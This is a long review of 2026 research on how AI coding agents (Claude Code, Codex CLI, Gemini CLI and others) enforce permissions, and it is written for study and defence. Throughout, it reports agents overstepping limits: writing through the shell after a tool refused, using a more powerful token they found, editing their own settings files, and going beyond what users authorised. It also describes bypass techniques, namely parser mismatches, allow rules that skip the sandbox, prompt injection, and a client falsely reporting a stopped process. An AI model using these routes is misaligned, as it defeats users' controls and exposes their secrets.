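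The count of 65 is a weaker measure of a user's exposure than it seems, because it gives a missing debugger the same weight as a missing file permission. An agent also runs on an operating system that already has most of these mechanisms. For example, a user can cap the memory of an agent's container, but the study still records the limit as missing because it lies outside the agent. The team based 84 of the 116 verdicts on its own analysis of documentation and design, without a test or a published measurement.

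The thirteen experiments are stronger evidence. They covered 25 mechanisms, and for most of them the documentation did not show whether code or only an instruction enforced a limit. The team ran Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0 in fresh containers with no route to the internet, and connected all three to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, through a relay. In scripted runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which shows whether the client blocks an action regardless of what a model would do. In real-model runs, the model chose its own actions, and the team repeated each of these setups five times.

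Afterwards, the team inspected the container's files and processes instead of relying on the tools' reports, a practice they had learned from their own mistakes. One tool had reported a deletion even though the client had rejected the command. In another test, two agents had tried to fetch a page with a tool that rejected the address, so the search for leftover content found nothing, and the team at first counted this as a pass. They corrected both errors before reporting results.

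Five runs can show that something happens but not how often. When all *n* runs agree, the lower end of the team's 95% interval is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²), which for five runs is 5 / 8.84, or 0.57. An action seen in all five runs might therefore occur in little more than half of all runs. This is less of a problem for the scripted results, since the client's code should respond the same way each time.

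The experimental results matched the earlier analysis for 16 of the 25 mechanisms, made it more precise for 7 and changed the verdict for 2, both from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues calculate that if the untested verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. This estimate is rough because they chose mechanisms that were unclear and safe to test, not a random sample.

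### A refused write goes through the shell

In one experiment, each agent had to write a marker file outside the project folder. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write, even in bypass mode, in which the client stops asking the user to approve actions. It also blocked the write when the request went through a symbolic link. Its shell tool wrote the same file unchecked. When a real model controlled the agent, it used the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Like Bell Main's agent, the model was trying to finish its task, and it used the shell as the next available option.

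Li and colleagues conclude that these clients enforce limits "per tool, not per process". The result for Gemini CLI supports this well, but the conclusion needs qualifying for the other two products. In their default modes, Codex CLI confines commands with an operating-system sandbox and Claude Code asks the user, and both protections worked in the tests. Shell commands got past them only in bypass mode, after the user had turned them off. Li and colleagues also state in an appendix that none of the three products' checks applies once the agent uses a shell command. This is too broad, because Codex CLI's sandbox does limit processes and worked when it was on.

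Many users do turn approvals off, so the results for bypass mode still matter. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much protection they lose. It added malicious material to 23 coding tasks and ran 2,500 trials on six agents that all used the same model. In the trials that compared approval settings, attacks succeeded 29.2% of the time when the client could still ask for approval and 95.6% when it approved everything automatically. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks with automatic approval, which is presumably why people choose it. The study also found the same gap between tools, in that an agent barred from using one tool or command could sometimes perform the forbidden operation through another that was still allowed.

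*Ring-0 by Default* found the same gap in network checks. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have a web-fetching tool that checks the address. Codex CLI has no such tool, so its model used the shell directly. Under all three clients, a shell command reached an internal machine.

In bypass mode, all three agents could also write to their own settings files, and Gemini CLI's agent could do so even in the milder mode that accepts file edits automatically. These files usually hold the user's permission rules, which are poorly protected if the agent they restrict can edit them. Li and colleagues showed only that the agent can change the file, not that the client then follows the changed version.

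### Background tasks and subagents

A user who notices a background process doing something unwanted will probably tell the agent to stop it. Claude Code could then report success and remove the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process by sending an interrupt to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Google's documentation says that the client returns the process IDs of background jobs, but the IDs it listed belonged to the shell that had launched each command, not to the command itself, so they seem less useful than the documentation suggests.

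A surviving process keeps whatever file and network access it had when it started. For example, if a development server that has read secrets.env is still running, the user may believe that the risk has ended because the agent's task list is empty. An operating-system tool that lists running processes would still show the server.

Scheduled work can also outlast a session. When the team resumed a Claude Code session, a scheduled task was still there, but the session had lost its earlier permission mode. Losing the mode is safer than keeping it, since a user who once allowed everything has to allow it again. The task did not run in the 200 seconds the team waited, so they could not tell which permissions it would have had.

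In all 45 runs, across three products and three permission modes, a subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when the agent that started it (its parent) could. An agent therefore could not escape this limit by delegating the work. Delegation does not reduce risk either, because a subagent that only has to summarise a folder gets the parent's full access. In OpenCode, another coding agent, subagents inherit the parent's deny rules but not its permissions, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems. Li and colleagues tested writes outside a folder, not whether a deny rule on reading secrets.env reaches subagents in the three products.

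Another experiment found that file rules do not cover copies of secrets held in environment variables. Programs often receive passwords in these variables when they start. Under all three clients, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. If a developer's launch script passes the database password to a server as an environment variable, the agent can get the password from the running server without opening secrets.env. This method does not expose a password that the server loads after it starts. The table gives the results by product, including how often a real model printed such a secret when the team asked it to.

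| Test by Li and colleagues | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project, bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shell writes outside the project, bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real model reaches an internal machine | 0 of 5; never tried | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Client stops a background task | Reports success, but the process survives | Yes | Has no stop tool |
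| Subagent has the parent's write access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real model prints another process's secret | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5; masked the value |

All three clients used the same model, so the differences between real-model runs probably come from each client's instructions and tools. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret, but no check required it to. The team ran every test without the interactive screen that most developers use. They did not aim to rank the products or measure how often attacks succeed.

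### What an approval leaves out

An approval can also omit effects of the command it names, as with the package script that read a login key during an approved build. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) compared 111 approvals with records of what happened afterwards, sorting the effects into six classes, such as file and network access. Forty of the approvals omitted at least one class of effect that occurred.

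Much of this gap could have been closed with information available at the time. When Zhang and colleagues added the effects a command of that type normally has, the number of incomplete approvals fell to 17. Adding details from the project's configuration reduced it to 13.

The paper also proves a limit on rules that use only the approval request. Suppose two projects use the same build command, but one project's build script works locally and the other's contacts the network. If the user wants to allow only the local one and the approval requests are identical, no such rule can decide both correctly. The rule has to use the script or something else that differs.

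On 17 workflows held back for testing, the team predicted effects before execution and added them to the approval records, which cut omitted effects from 10 to 3. But their policy then required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. In 9 of those, the command's type already implied every class of effect it turned out to have.

### Comparing the checker with the shell

Jieyu Li of Fudan University, who was not part of the *Ring-0* team, examines the check on shell commands more closely in *ParseGap* (2026). In the eight agents Li studied, the client works out what a command means and compares it with the user's rules. If the rules allow the command, the client passes the original text to a shell, which interprets it from scratch. The computer therefore carries out the shell's interpretation, which may differ from the one the client approved.

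Li's test runs both interpretations on the same text. The vendor's own unmodified checker gives its verdict. Separately, the shell runs the command in an isolated container with no network, while monitors record which programs start and which files change for good. A fixed policy defines the forbidden effects. If *E*(*s*) is the set of effects that command *s* has when it runs, and *F* is the set of forbidden effects, the checker commits a violation when

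*E*(*s*) ∩ *F* ≠ ∅ and the checker allows *s*.

Li excluded commands that look dangerous but do nothing forbidden, so they don't affect a checker's results. That left 4,174 test cases with forbidden effects, in six collections. One collection has 33 cases that replay attacks from published security advisories, and the checkers each let through between 2 and 21 of them.

Li counted 171 advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 that describe ways to bypass the approval of shell commands. Ten mainstream agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, account for 58 of them, and the other 113 concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The total shows that the problem is widespread, but the counts are a poor way to compare products, because agents that attract more scrutiny tend to collect more advisories.

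### Parsing, utilities and confinement

Li traced the violations to 17 causes. Two were permissive defaults, where the client behaved as documented. Most of the others occurred at one of three points.

At the parsing stage, the client and the shell can place the boundary between commands differently. Because of a flaw in a shared parsing library, Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI both missed a second command and never applied their deny rules to it. Li reported the flaw privately in November 2026 and withheld the details. The strictness of the parser made a large difference. In the largest collection, of 2,685 cases, the share that checkers allowed ranged from 3.6% for Codex CLI to 48.7% for Cline.

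The next kind of mismatch occurs even when the client parses the command perfectly. Many small programs for inspecting files can also write a file or start another program, depending on their arguments. A client that approves such a program by name approves these other uses too. Li tested eight checkers on 55 cases of this kind. Continue allowed 9, Mistral Vibe allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47. Mistral Vibe's result was helped by its special checks for 15 programs.

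The last point is confinement, where the mismatch involved Codex CLI. Its read-only sandbox, tested alone, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 of these cases. In the complete product, however, a rule that pre-approved a command also made it run outside the sandbox. The rules approved 39 of the 55 cases, so the sandbox would not have protected the user in those. The figure of 39 comes from combining the checker's verdicts with this behaviour. Li confirmed the behaviour in ten live runs, none of which started the sandbox.

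OpenAI's *Rules* documents this behavior, defining the effect of an allow rule as "Run the command outside the sandbox without prompting." Li still counts it as a defect, with good reason. A user who chooses a read-only sandbox and then approves a few inspection programs has no obvious reason to think the approvals weaken the sandbox. Documentation helps only if the user connects the two settings. OpenAI could keep the feature and avoid the surprise by separating permission to run a command from permission to run it outside the sandbox.

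This is the most important result in *ParseGap* for secrets.env. Codex CLI relies on its sandbox to stop local commands from reading a denied file, so a command that runs outside the sandbox could presumably read it. Approving one harmless-looking program could therefore restore access to a file the user had blocked.

Li ran the eight complete products with two models to see whether the mismatches occur in practice. In the seven products where Li set up restrictions, forbidden effects occurred in 56 of 66 trials. Only Qwen Code's check stopped a test command as Li had written it, once with each model. In most of the other trials without a forbidden effect, the model declined to run the command. Li told the models directly to run the test commands, so these rates do not predict how often users will suffer an attack. Hiding instructions in a project file also worked in smaller sets of trials,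 but less reliably. In Roo Code, it succeeded in all five trials with one model and in one of five with the other.

### ShellPlan, which runs only what it checked

Li's repair, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation by never giving the command's text to a shell. It translates the command once into a plan that lists the programs to start, their arguments and any files that will receive output. It checks the plan against the user's policy and a list of permitted arguments for each program. If the plan passes, ShellPlan starts the programs itself. Some arguments take their final value only as the command runs, so it checks those again just before starting the program. If it cannot interpret something, it leaves the decision to the user. It never changes the operating system's sandbox.

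The list of permitted arguments was essential. An early version that interpreted commands only once but lacked this list still allowed 32 of the 55 cases in which an inspection program has other uses.

In the main comparison, ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten ordinary ones. Four of the ordinary tasks deliberately called for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. The table compares ShellPlan with Roo Code's checker and with having no check.

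| Result | No check | Roo Code's checker | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack runs that succeeded | 62 of 90 | 56 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Standard development tasks completed | 53 of 60 | 45 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Tasks calling for unsupported features completed | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| All ordinary tasks completed | 93 of 100 | 84 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

Most of the 19 lost tasks were ones that Li had designed to cause trouble. With ShellPlan, six frontier models completed 56 of their 60 ordinary tasks, including every standard one, because they usually found another way to do the work when ShellPlan refused a command. But the four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 ordinary tasks to 18. No one was present to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred to a human, so a developer who was present would lose fewer tasks but see more prompts.

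In recorded sessions from real projects, the loss depended heavily on the agent's habits. ShellPlan accepted 75% of the read-only steps in one set of sessions and none in another, where the agent began every command by changing folders, which ShellPlan did not support. Li suggests that a later version could keep track of the current folder.

The result of 0 out of 90 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Li built both the attacks and the defence, so someone else might find weaknesses that Li missed. Two rounds of review found 14 security problems, which Li fixed before freezing the version used in the comparison. A third round found one more case, which remains open.

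Li proves that ShellPlan starts only the programs in the plan it approved, apart from a few fixed checks of its own. Li also proves a limit on which files those programs can change, but this proof relies on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker controls only the project's files and the text that the agent reads, so the programs and settings elsewhere on the machine are trustworthy. The second is that each listed program behaves as described in ShellPlan. Li tested part of the second assumption by trying 1,213 program options, and found no case in which ShellPlan interpreted an option's arguments differently from the program.

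The proof about file changes covers only commands made up entirely of listed programs, which are about twenty inspection tools and a few read-only Git operations. It excludes test runners and package managers because they execute whatever code the project contains. When Li allowed a test runner in the recorded sessions, 44 of 398 accepted steps had effects that the read-only policy did not permit, and all 44 were test runs. ShellPlan would therefore not have helped with the test suite that loads secrets.env and prints the password in an error message.

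ShellPlan also cannot check what the client does without a tool call. Li connected it to an unmodified copy of Codex CLI, where it stopped all five attacks that had succeeded against the ordinary product. But before the model's first turn, Codex CLI ran a program specified in the project's Git configuration. The program ran outside the sandbox, and the user had not marked the project as trusted. Li had to prevent this separately by changing how Codex CLI started.

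*ParseGap* does not measure leaks, so it provides only indirect evidence about data leaving a machine. Li's threat model excludes approved commands that read files outside the project folder, and the tests treated only file changes and unapproved programs as forbidden effects. Under the tests' read-only policy, a command that printed secrets.env into the conversation would have counted as harmless inspection. The results still cast doubt on deny rules that depend on a command's text, because a parsing error that hides a command from a rule against writing could also hide one from a rule against reading.

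## Experiments on written rules and on models that judge permission

Fixed rules can't cover everything a user would object to, and a user who leaves an agent running for hours isn't there to answer permission prompts. Some products therefore add a rules file or a second model that judges proposed actions.

A rules file in the project's top folder lists in ordinary language what the agent should do and avoid. These rules are instructions to the model, so the client does not enforce them. The client does enforce a judging model's decisions by blocking any action the judge rejects. But the judge can reject only the actions the client submits, and the client never submits work it starts itself, such as Grok Build's background upload.

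### A rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a 278-word rules file on Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programming projects with the rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri turned off the agents' approval prompts to measure the effect of the rules file alone.

All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four boundaries. In one set of tasks, a service refused the agent's request, but the agent could have completed the job through an older route marked "do not use". In another, the agent's access token had expired, and a more powerful token was in a file near instructions for a destructive command. A third set contained planted instructions to send the agent's token to another address, and a fourth contained a recommendation for an invented software package. For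 these tasks, Dhuri added a rule about the boundary to the rules file.

The first three boundaries involved network requests, so Dhuri could put a gate in front of the simulated service. The gate was a filter, with no model in it, that blocked and logged any request on a fixed list. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate. Because of a script error, those two conditions always ran with the gate, and only the neutral-file condition ran without it.

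| Condition | Gate | Runs in which the agent sent a forbidden request | Runs in which one reached the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | On | 3 of 45 | 0 |
| Rules file | On | 2 of 45 | 0 |
| Neutral file | Off | 7 of 45 | 7 (the service itself refused in 3) |

The gate blocked forbidden requests in 5 of the first 90 runs. In the other 85, no forbidden request reached the service because the agents sent none. Dhuri also distinguishes the gate's effect from the agents' own behavior. OpenCode made all 5 attempts and accounted for 6 of the 7 ungated runs, so the gate mattered mainly for that agent.

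The higher rate in the ungated runs does not show that the gate deterred agents. An agent generally learns about a gate only when the gate blocks a request. The gated and ungated runs also differed in other ways, such as using different files, and the gate removed the planted text from 6 of the gated runs.

Because of the script error, the study also cannot show how far the rules file alone would have prevented crossings of the three network boundaries. The difference between three attempts and two is too small to interpret. One result suggests that the file may have helped. In all 5 of its runs without a file, OpenCode used the more powerful token it had found. With the rules file, the token never reached the service, though the gate had to block one attempt to use it.

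The file had a clearer effect on ordinary work. Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule required a key on any request a program might repeat, to prevent double processing. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the project where the task had not asked for it, and the hidden tests then failed. Its reading was defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest interpretation. The effect of a rules file therefore depends on how each agent reads it, whereas the gate blocked the same requests for all of them. The gate's weakness is that someone has to list the forbidden requests in advance, which was easy for Dhuri, who had built the boundaries.

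### What the judging model sees

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model judges whether actions are permitted. Recent versions start interactive sessions in this mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the client applies the user's permission rules first. It then allows most read-only actions, and most file edits inside the project, without sending them to the judge. Nearly everything else goes to the judge, mainly shell commands and network requests. The judge receives the user's messages, the project's rules file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might influence it to approve something, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's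 text.

Codex's judge, Auto-review, has a narrower job because it reviews only requests to act outside the operating-system sandbox, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's illustration from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox, so the judge did not review them. It approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, "there is nothing to review" if the user has set Codex never to ask for approval.

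Neither judge replaces a deny rule on secrets.env. Codex can read the file inside its default sandbox, and Claude Code allows reads within the project without review, so the password can enter the model channel without either judge reviewing the read. Telling the agent in conversation not to read the file does not change this. Claude Code's judge enforces such requests only on the actions it reviews, and the requests can be lost when the client condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs "a hard guarantee".

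A judge can catch things that no fixed rule describes, but only among the actions it sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. In another case, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. The same commands would be fine in other situations, so a rule against them would block legitimate work. The judge also considers what a script does if the agent wrote it earlier in the session, so it might have stopped the script that Bell Main's agent used to get around a blocked edit.

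In Anthropic's tests, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a set of changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of this general kind.

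### When the request is vague

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on requests that left the limits unclear. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or Git branches. An answer key defined what the user had authorised, but many of the requests stated it vaguely. In April, the team ran the requests in Claude Code's auto mode and recorded 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 exceeded the user's authorisation, and 115 of those (81.0%) went ahead.

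The judge saw only 91 of the 142 and approved 64 (70.3%). The 51 it did not see were file edits inside the project. When an expected command was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. It used the next available tool, much as Gemini CLI's agent turned to the shell in the *Ring-0* experiments. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be ambiguous.

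Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, asked how much of the problem came from the ambiguity itself. They gave the same 128 requests to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, whose agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions for their judges to review. The judges approved 54% of those proposed in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. They also refused some authorised actions, at rates that did not differ significantly from their refusals of out-of-scope ones, so the study found no statistical evidence that the judges could tell the two apart on these tasks.

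However, 132 of the 143 actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of earlier commands, so the judges had little information to judge them by. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. A careful human with the same information could have made the same mistake. The 81% that Ji and colleagues found probably also reflects missing information, since it came from the same requests and answer key.

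Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions to the judges without carrying them out. This time they added a short statement of what the user allowed, such as deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a named owner and component.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Wrongly approved, before → after the statement | Authorised actions wrongly refused, before → after |
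|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% → 20–26% (two runs) | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the original results because the judges do not always make the same decision about the same action. Each judge assessed its own agent's actions, so the table is a poor way to rank the products. The improvement within each product is more informative because both kinds of error fell, whereas a judge that had merely become stricter would have refused more authorised actions.

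Nine models judged all 143 out-of-scope actions and a sample of 84 authorised ones under the same procedure. Stating the authorised scope cut wrong approvals from 58% to 9% and wrong refusals from 25% to 9%. Adding the output of earlier commands did not reduce wrong approvals overall when the scope was unstated, but reduced them to 2% when it was stated. Earlier output can help because a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and the job's owner may appear only in an earlier listing. Claude Code's judge does not receive such listings. Including them would help with these cases, but would also expose the judge to text that an attacker or the agent might control.

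A stronger model did not solve the problem either, and made no improvement in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, replacing the usual judge with Claude Opus 5.5 cut wrong approvals from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model declined to answer any request that reached the judge's second, more careful stage. The client treats a missing answer as a refusal. The replacement also raised wrong refusals from 23 to 134 in a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

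Some errors remained even when the judge rated an action as poorly authorised. Codex's judge rates authorisation and risk separately and can approve such an action if the risk seems acceptable, whereas a deny rule blocks the actions it covers regardless of risk. In one run with the scope stated, the judge rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, usually citing their limited or reversible effects.

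The statement helped the agents even more than the judges. When all three products repeated the 128 tasks with it, their agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Without it, 91 of 384 runs had ended with out-of-scope changes. Precise instructions can therefore prevent many mistakes without enforcement. But Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so each was complete and correct. They did not test the partial or mistaken statements that users might write.

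They also say that their results do not measure protection against adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each refusal. Every out-of-scope action in the study came from an ordinary request, and nobody planted text in the judges' input. The team also ran tasks containing malicious instructions for the agents, but these measured only the rate of wrong refusals. An attacker who can keep trying needs to find only one wording that the judge accepts. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems to provide "deterministic guarantees".

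### Actions the judge never receives

Better information and better models can improve a judge's decisions, but they do not change which actions it receives. Let *v* be the share of forbidden actions that the client submits to the judge, and *m* the share of those that the judge wrongly approves. If nothing else stops the unsubmitted actions, the share that goes ahead is

1 − *v*(1 − *m*).

In the experiment by Ji and colleagues, the judge checked 91 of the 142 actions (*v* = 91/142) and mistakenly allowed 64 of those (*m* = 64/91). Together with the 51 it never checked, 81% of the actions went through. Even a perfect judge would have left those 51, or 36%, unblocked. An upload like Grok Build's is never checked (*v* = 0), so it goes ahead however good the judge is.

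The judge cannot always tell from a submitted action what it will do. For example, the judge has good reason to approve an ordinary test command, even if the tests then print the password from secrets.env.

If the client does not submit an action for review, a model can judge that action only if something outside the client intercepts it. AgentBouncer works this way, with a model deciding whether to allow system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system.

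## Tests of enforcement beneath the agent

An operating system can restrict a process in ways that the process cannot undo. On Linux, for example, a program can use the kernel's Landlock feature to limit which files it may open. The program can later tighten that limit but not loosen it, and every process it starts inherits the limit. If a client starts its shell commands under a limit that excludes secrets.env, neither a test runner nor a development server it leaves running overnight can open that file. ferstar also relied on the operating system when he locked ZCode's archive folder, though his lock only blocked writes to that folder.

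The drawback is that someone must decide in advance which files a task will need. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a sandbox fitted the work badly. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, while others let the agent delete project files or leak passwords that it could reach inside the sandbox. Clients often offered to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off.

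Several systems published in 2026 try to make such limits more flexible. They intercept system calls, put a new filesystem between the agent and the disk, or run the whole agent in a virtual machine.

### A judge for system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) moves the judging model below the shell. When a tool tries to open a file, start a program, manage a process or use the network, the Linux kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a monitor outside the tool's container. The monitor looks for an existing decision from earlier in the session or in a fixed profile of 60 permissions. If it finds none, it calls the judge, which receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the file or address involved. The judge decides whether the access is safe, and must be more certain when the access seems less necessary. If it refuses, the tool receives an ordinary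 permission error and the action does not happen.

The design is affordable because most decisions never reach the judge. Coding tasks produced an average of 28,167 decisions each, of which the judge made 7.8. Joos and Pradel calculate that judging every system call would have cost about $13 and taken 25.5 hours per task. AgentBouncer added $0.0036 and 47 seconds to tasks that otherwise took about a minute.

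The main test combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing an attack, for a total of 340 cases. In each case, the agent also had a real programming problem to solve. Attacks succeeded in 99.4% of cases without a defence and 10.6% with AgentBouncer. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.9% of the problems with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it, so AgentBouncer did not noticeably interfere with the agent's work.

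The results support the earlier argument that a judge needs to see what a command does. In one group of cases, the project's own code launched the attack when the agent ran the tests or imported the project. Drift, a defence that judges tool calls against a plan, missed all of these attacks, while AgentBouncer let 7.1% of them succeed. Timing also mattered. AgentSentinel, which watches system events but reacts only afterwards, let through 33.8% of all 340 attacks. Of those it let through, 24 took full effect even though it killed the process responsible.

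Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer did something that looked harmless on its own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one set of cases, the judge usually let an attacker's program read a security settings file but blocked every attempt to send the contents to an outside server. That is reasonable if the danger is a stranger's server, but it does not help a user who wants to keep secrets.env from the agent's vendor, because the contents can reach the vendor as soon as a tool prints them. Joos and Pradel do not count this as harm because they trust the client and the model's provider.

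The judge's instructions are also ambiguous about such a file, because they require it to allow access to the project folder but to refuse access to credential files unless the task needs them. A user can resolve this ambiguity by adding a denial to the fixed profile, where denials override permissions. The denial then applies to any program that a tool starts.

That protection should also cover a server that outlives the tool call, because child processes on Linux inherit this kind of interception. But AgentBouncer discards its record of the tool call when the tool returns, so the judge would lack the information it normally uses to assess the server's actions. The published evaluation does not test this case.

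A version without the judge refused everything outside the fixed profile and stopped all 340 attacks. But the agent solved only 8.2% of its problems, because it could no longer write to the project.

### A filesystem that holds back changes

YoloFS, a filesystem built by Zhong and colleagues, sits on top of the existing one and appears as the whole disk to every shell command the agent runs. Changes go to a staging area, and the user decides at the end of the session whether to keep them. After each command, the agent sees a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state.

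Reads need separate treatment because reading a password can't be undone. YoloFS lets the user attach a rule to any path. The rule can allow access, deny it, permit only reading, or make the program wait while the user decides. It applies to any program that tries to open the file, and the user can change it without restarting anything. If an approved build runs a malicious package script that tries to read a login key, the user sees a request to read that specific key.

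Zhong and colleagues tested staging on 11 tasks in which a routine command also damaged the project, such as a formatting tool that deleted the documentation. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user about the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the job, as when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. The original files were still safe because the user had not yet accepted the changes.

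On the same 11 tasks, Codex's sandbox blocked each command, and the client then asked the user whether to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do. Zhong and colleagues counted these outcomes as neither successes nor failures, because a user could easily have approved the command.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to step in an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Codex with its default sandbox also averaged 0.4 and completed every task, so YoloFS's advantage over a default sandbox is in what it asks the user rather than how often. YoloFS adds little delay. In a test that repeatedly changed and rebuilt the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to save more than 100,000 files at the end.

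These results mainly concern damage to files. A deny rule in YoloFS would stop a test suite from reading secrets.env, but YoloFS does not restrict the network, so a program can send anything it is allowed to read. Coverage also depends on how the user connects YoloFS to the agent. In the published setup, a hook in the client runs each command inside YoloFS, but the client itself runs outside it, so file tools that run within the client would presumably bypass YoloFS. The routine tests did not cover this case because Zhong and colleagues told the agents to use shell commands.

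### A boundary around the whole agent

KAIROS, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues placed outside a small virtual machine, also confines the client. The virtual machine has its own kernel, unlike a container, which shares the host's. The agent accesses the project folder through a program on the host, and a firewall rule sends all network traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. These controls therefore apply whether a request comes from a tool call, a script or a helper program that the client started.

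KAIROS can also postpone a decision. Suppose the agent follows an online guide and installs a hook, a script that Git will run before each commit. Installing a useful hook looks the same as installing a malicious one, so KAIROS holds the change in a staging area and lets the agent continue. If the hook later tries to send a private key to an unknown server, the monitor blocks it, and a judge uses that evidence to discard the hook. A monitor that can hold an action and release it later can enforce more policies than Schneider's monitors, which had to allow or stop each step as it came.

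With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without a defence. On a related benchmark, an attacker who rewrote each attack over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. KAIROS most clearly reduced performance on open-ended tasks under attack, where the agent completed 37.1% of its work, down from 55.5%, because later steps often depended on actions that KAIROS was still holding.

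None of these attacks tested the virtual machine's boundary, because the benchmarks simulate their tools in memory. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to connect the policy and the judge to those tools. The percentages therefore measure how well KAIROS decides, while the claim that nothing gets around it is based on its design. They did time the real boundary, which added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. The judge's calls added 17.7% to the number of tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors charge for.

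KAIROS mainly controls what the agent changes and sends. The agent can read the project folder, and the policy can mark a file's contents as sensitive and restrict where they may go. But when traffic is bound for the model's provider, the monitor only decrypts and logs it before releasing it, so any password in that traffic is released too.

### Approvals that do not stop the action

Containing a process does not guarantee that an approval prompt works. Khan tested six frameworks for building agents, five of which ask for approval before acting. In all five, when an agent requested two actions in the same step and one needed approval, the framework paused that action but ran the other. If the other action was the one with consequences, the user's refusal came too late to prevent them.

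Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause went ahead while the user was still deciding, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. In another experiment, four live models made 1,200 runs on tasks chosen to trigger the fault, and in 215 of those runs an action went ahead during the pause. The rate ranged from 0% for a DeepSeek model to 44% for GPT-4o, depending on how often the model requested both actions together.

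These rates do not describe everyday use. On a separate benchmark of customer-service tasks, models usually made changes one at a time, and none of the 71 relevant groups of actions paired a change with a harmless lookup. But when tasks called for two changes, such as deploying a program and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs, so an approval system should not depend on models making changes one at a time.

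Cancelling a run had a similar weakness. If the tool was running on a separate thread, its action could still take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. Claude Code similarly reported that it had stopped a background task that was still running.

Khan's gate, SoundGate, holds each such action until the user decides. It also records refusals and rejects anything that arrives after a cancellation. No action got past it in the same 1,200 runs. It adds about a millisecond to each write and can handle about 12,000 requests a second, but developers have to connect their tools to it.

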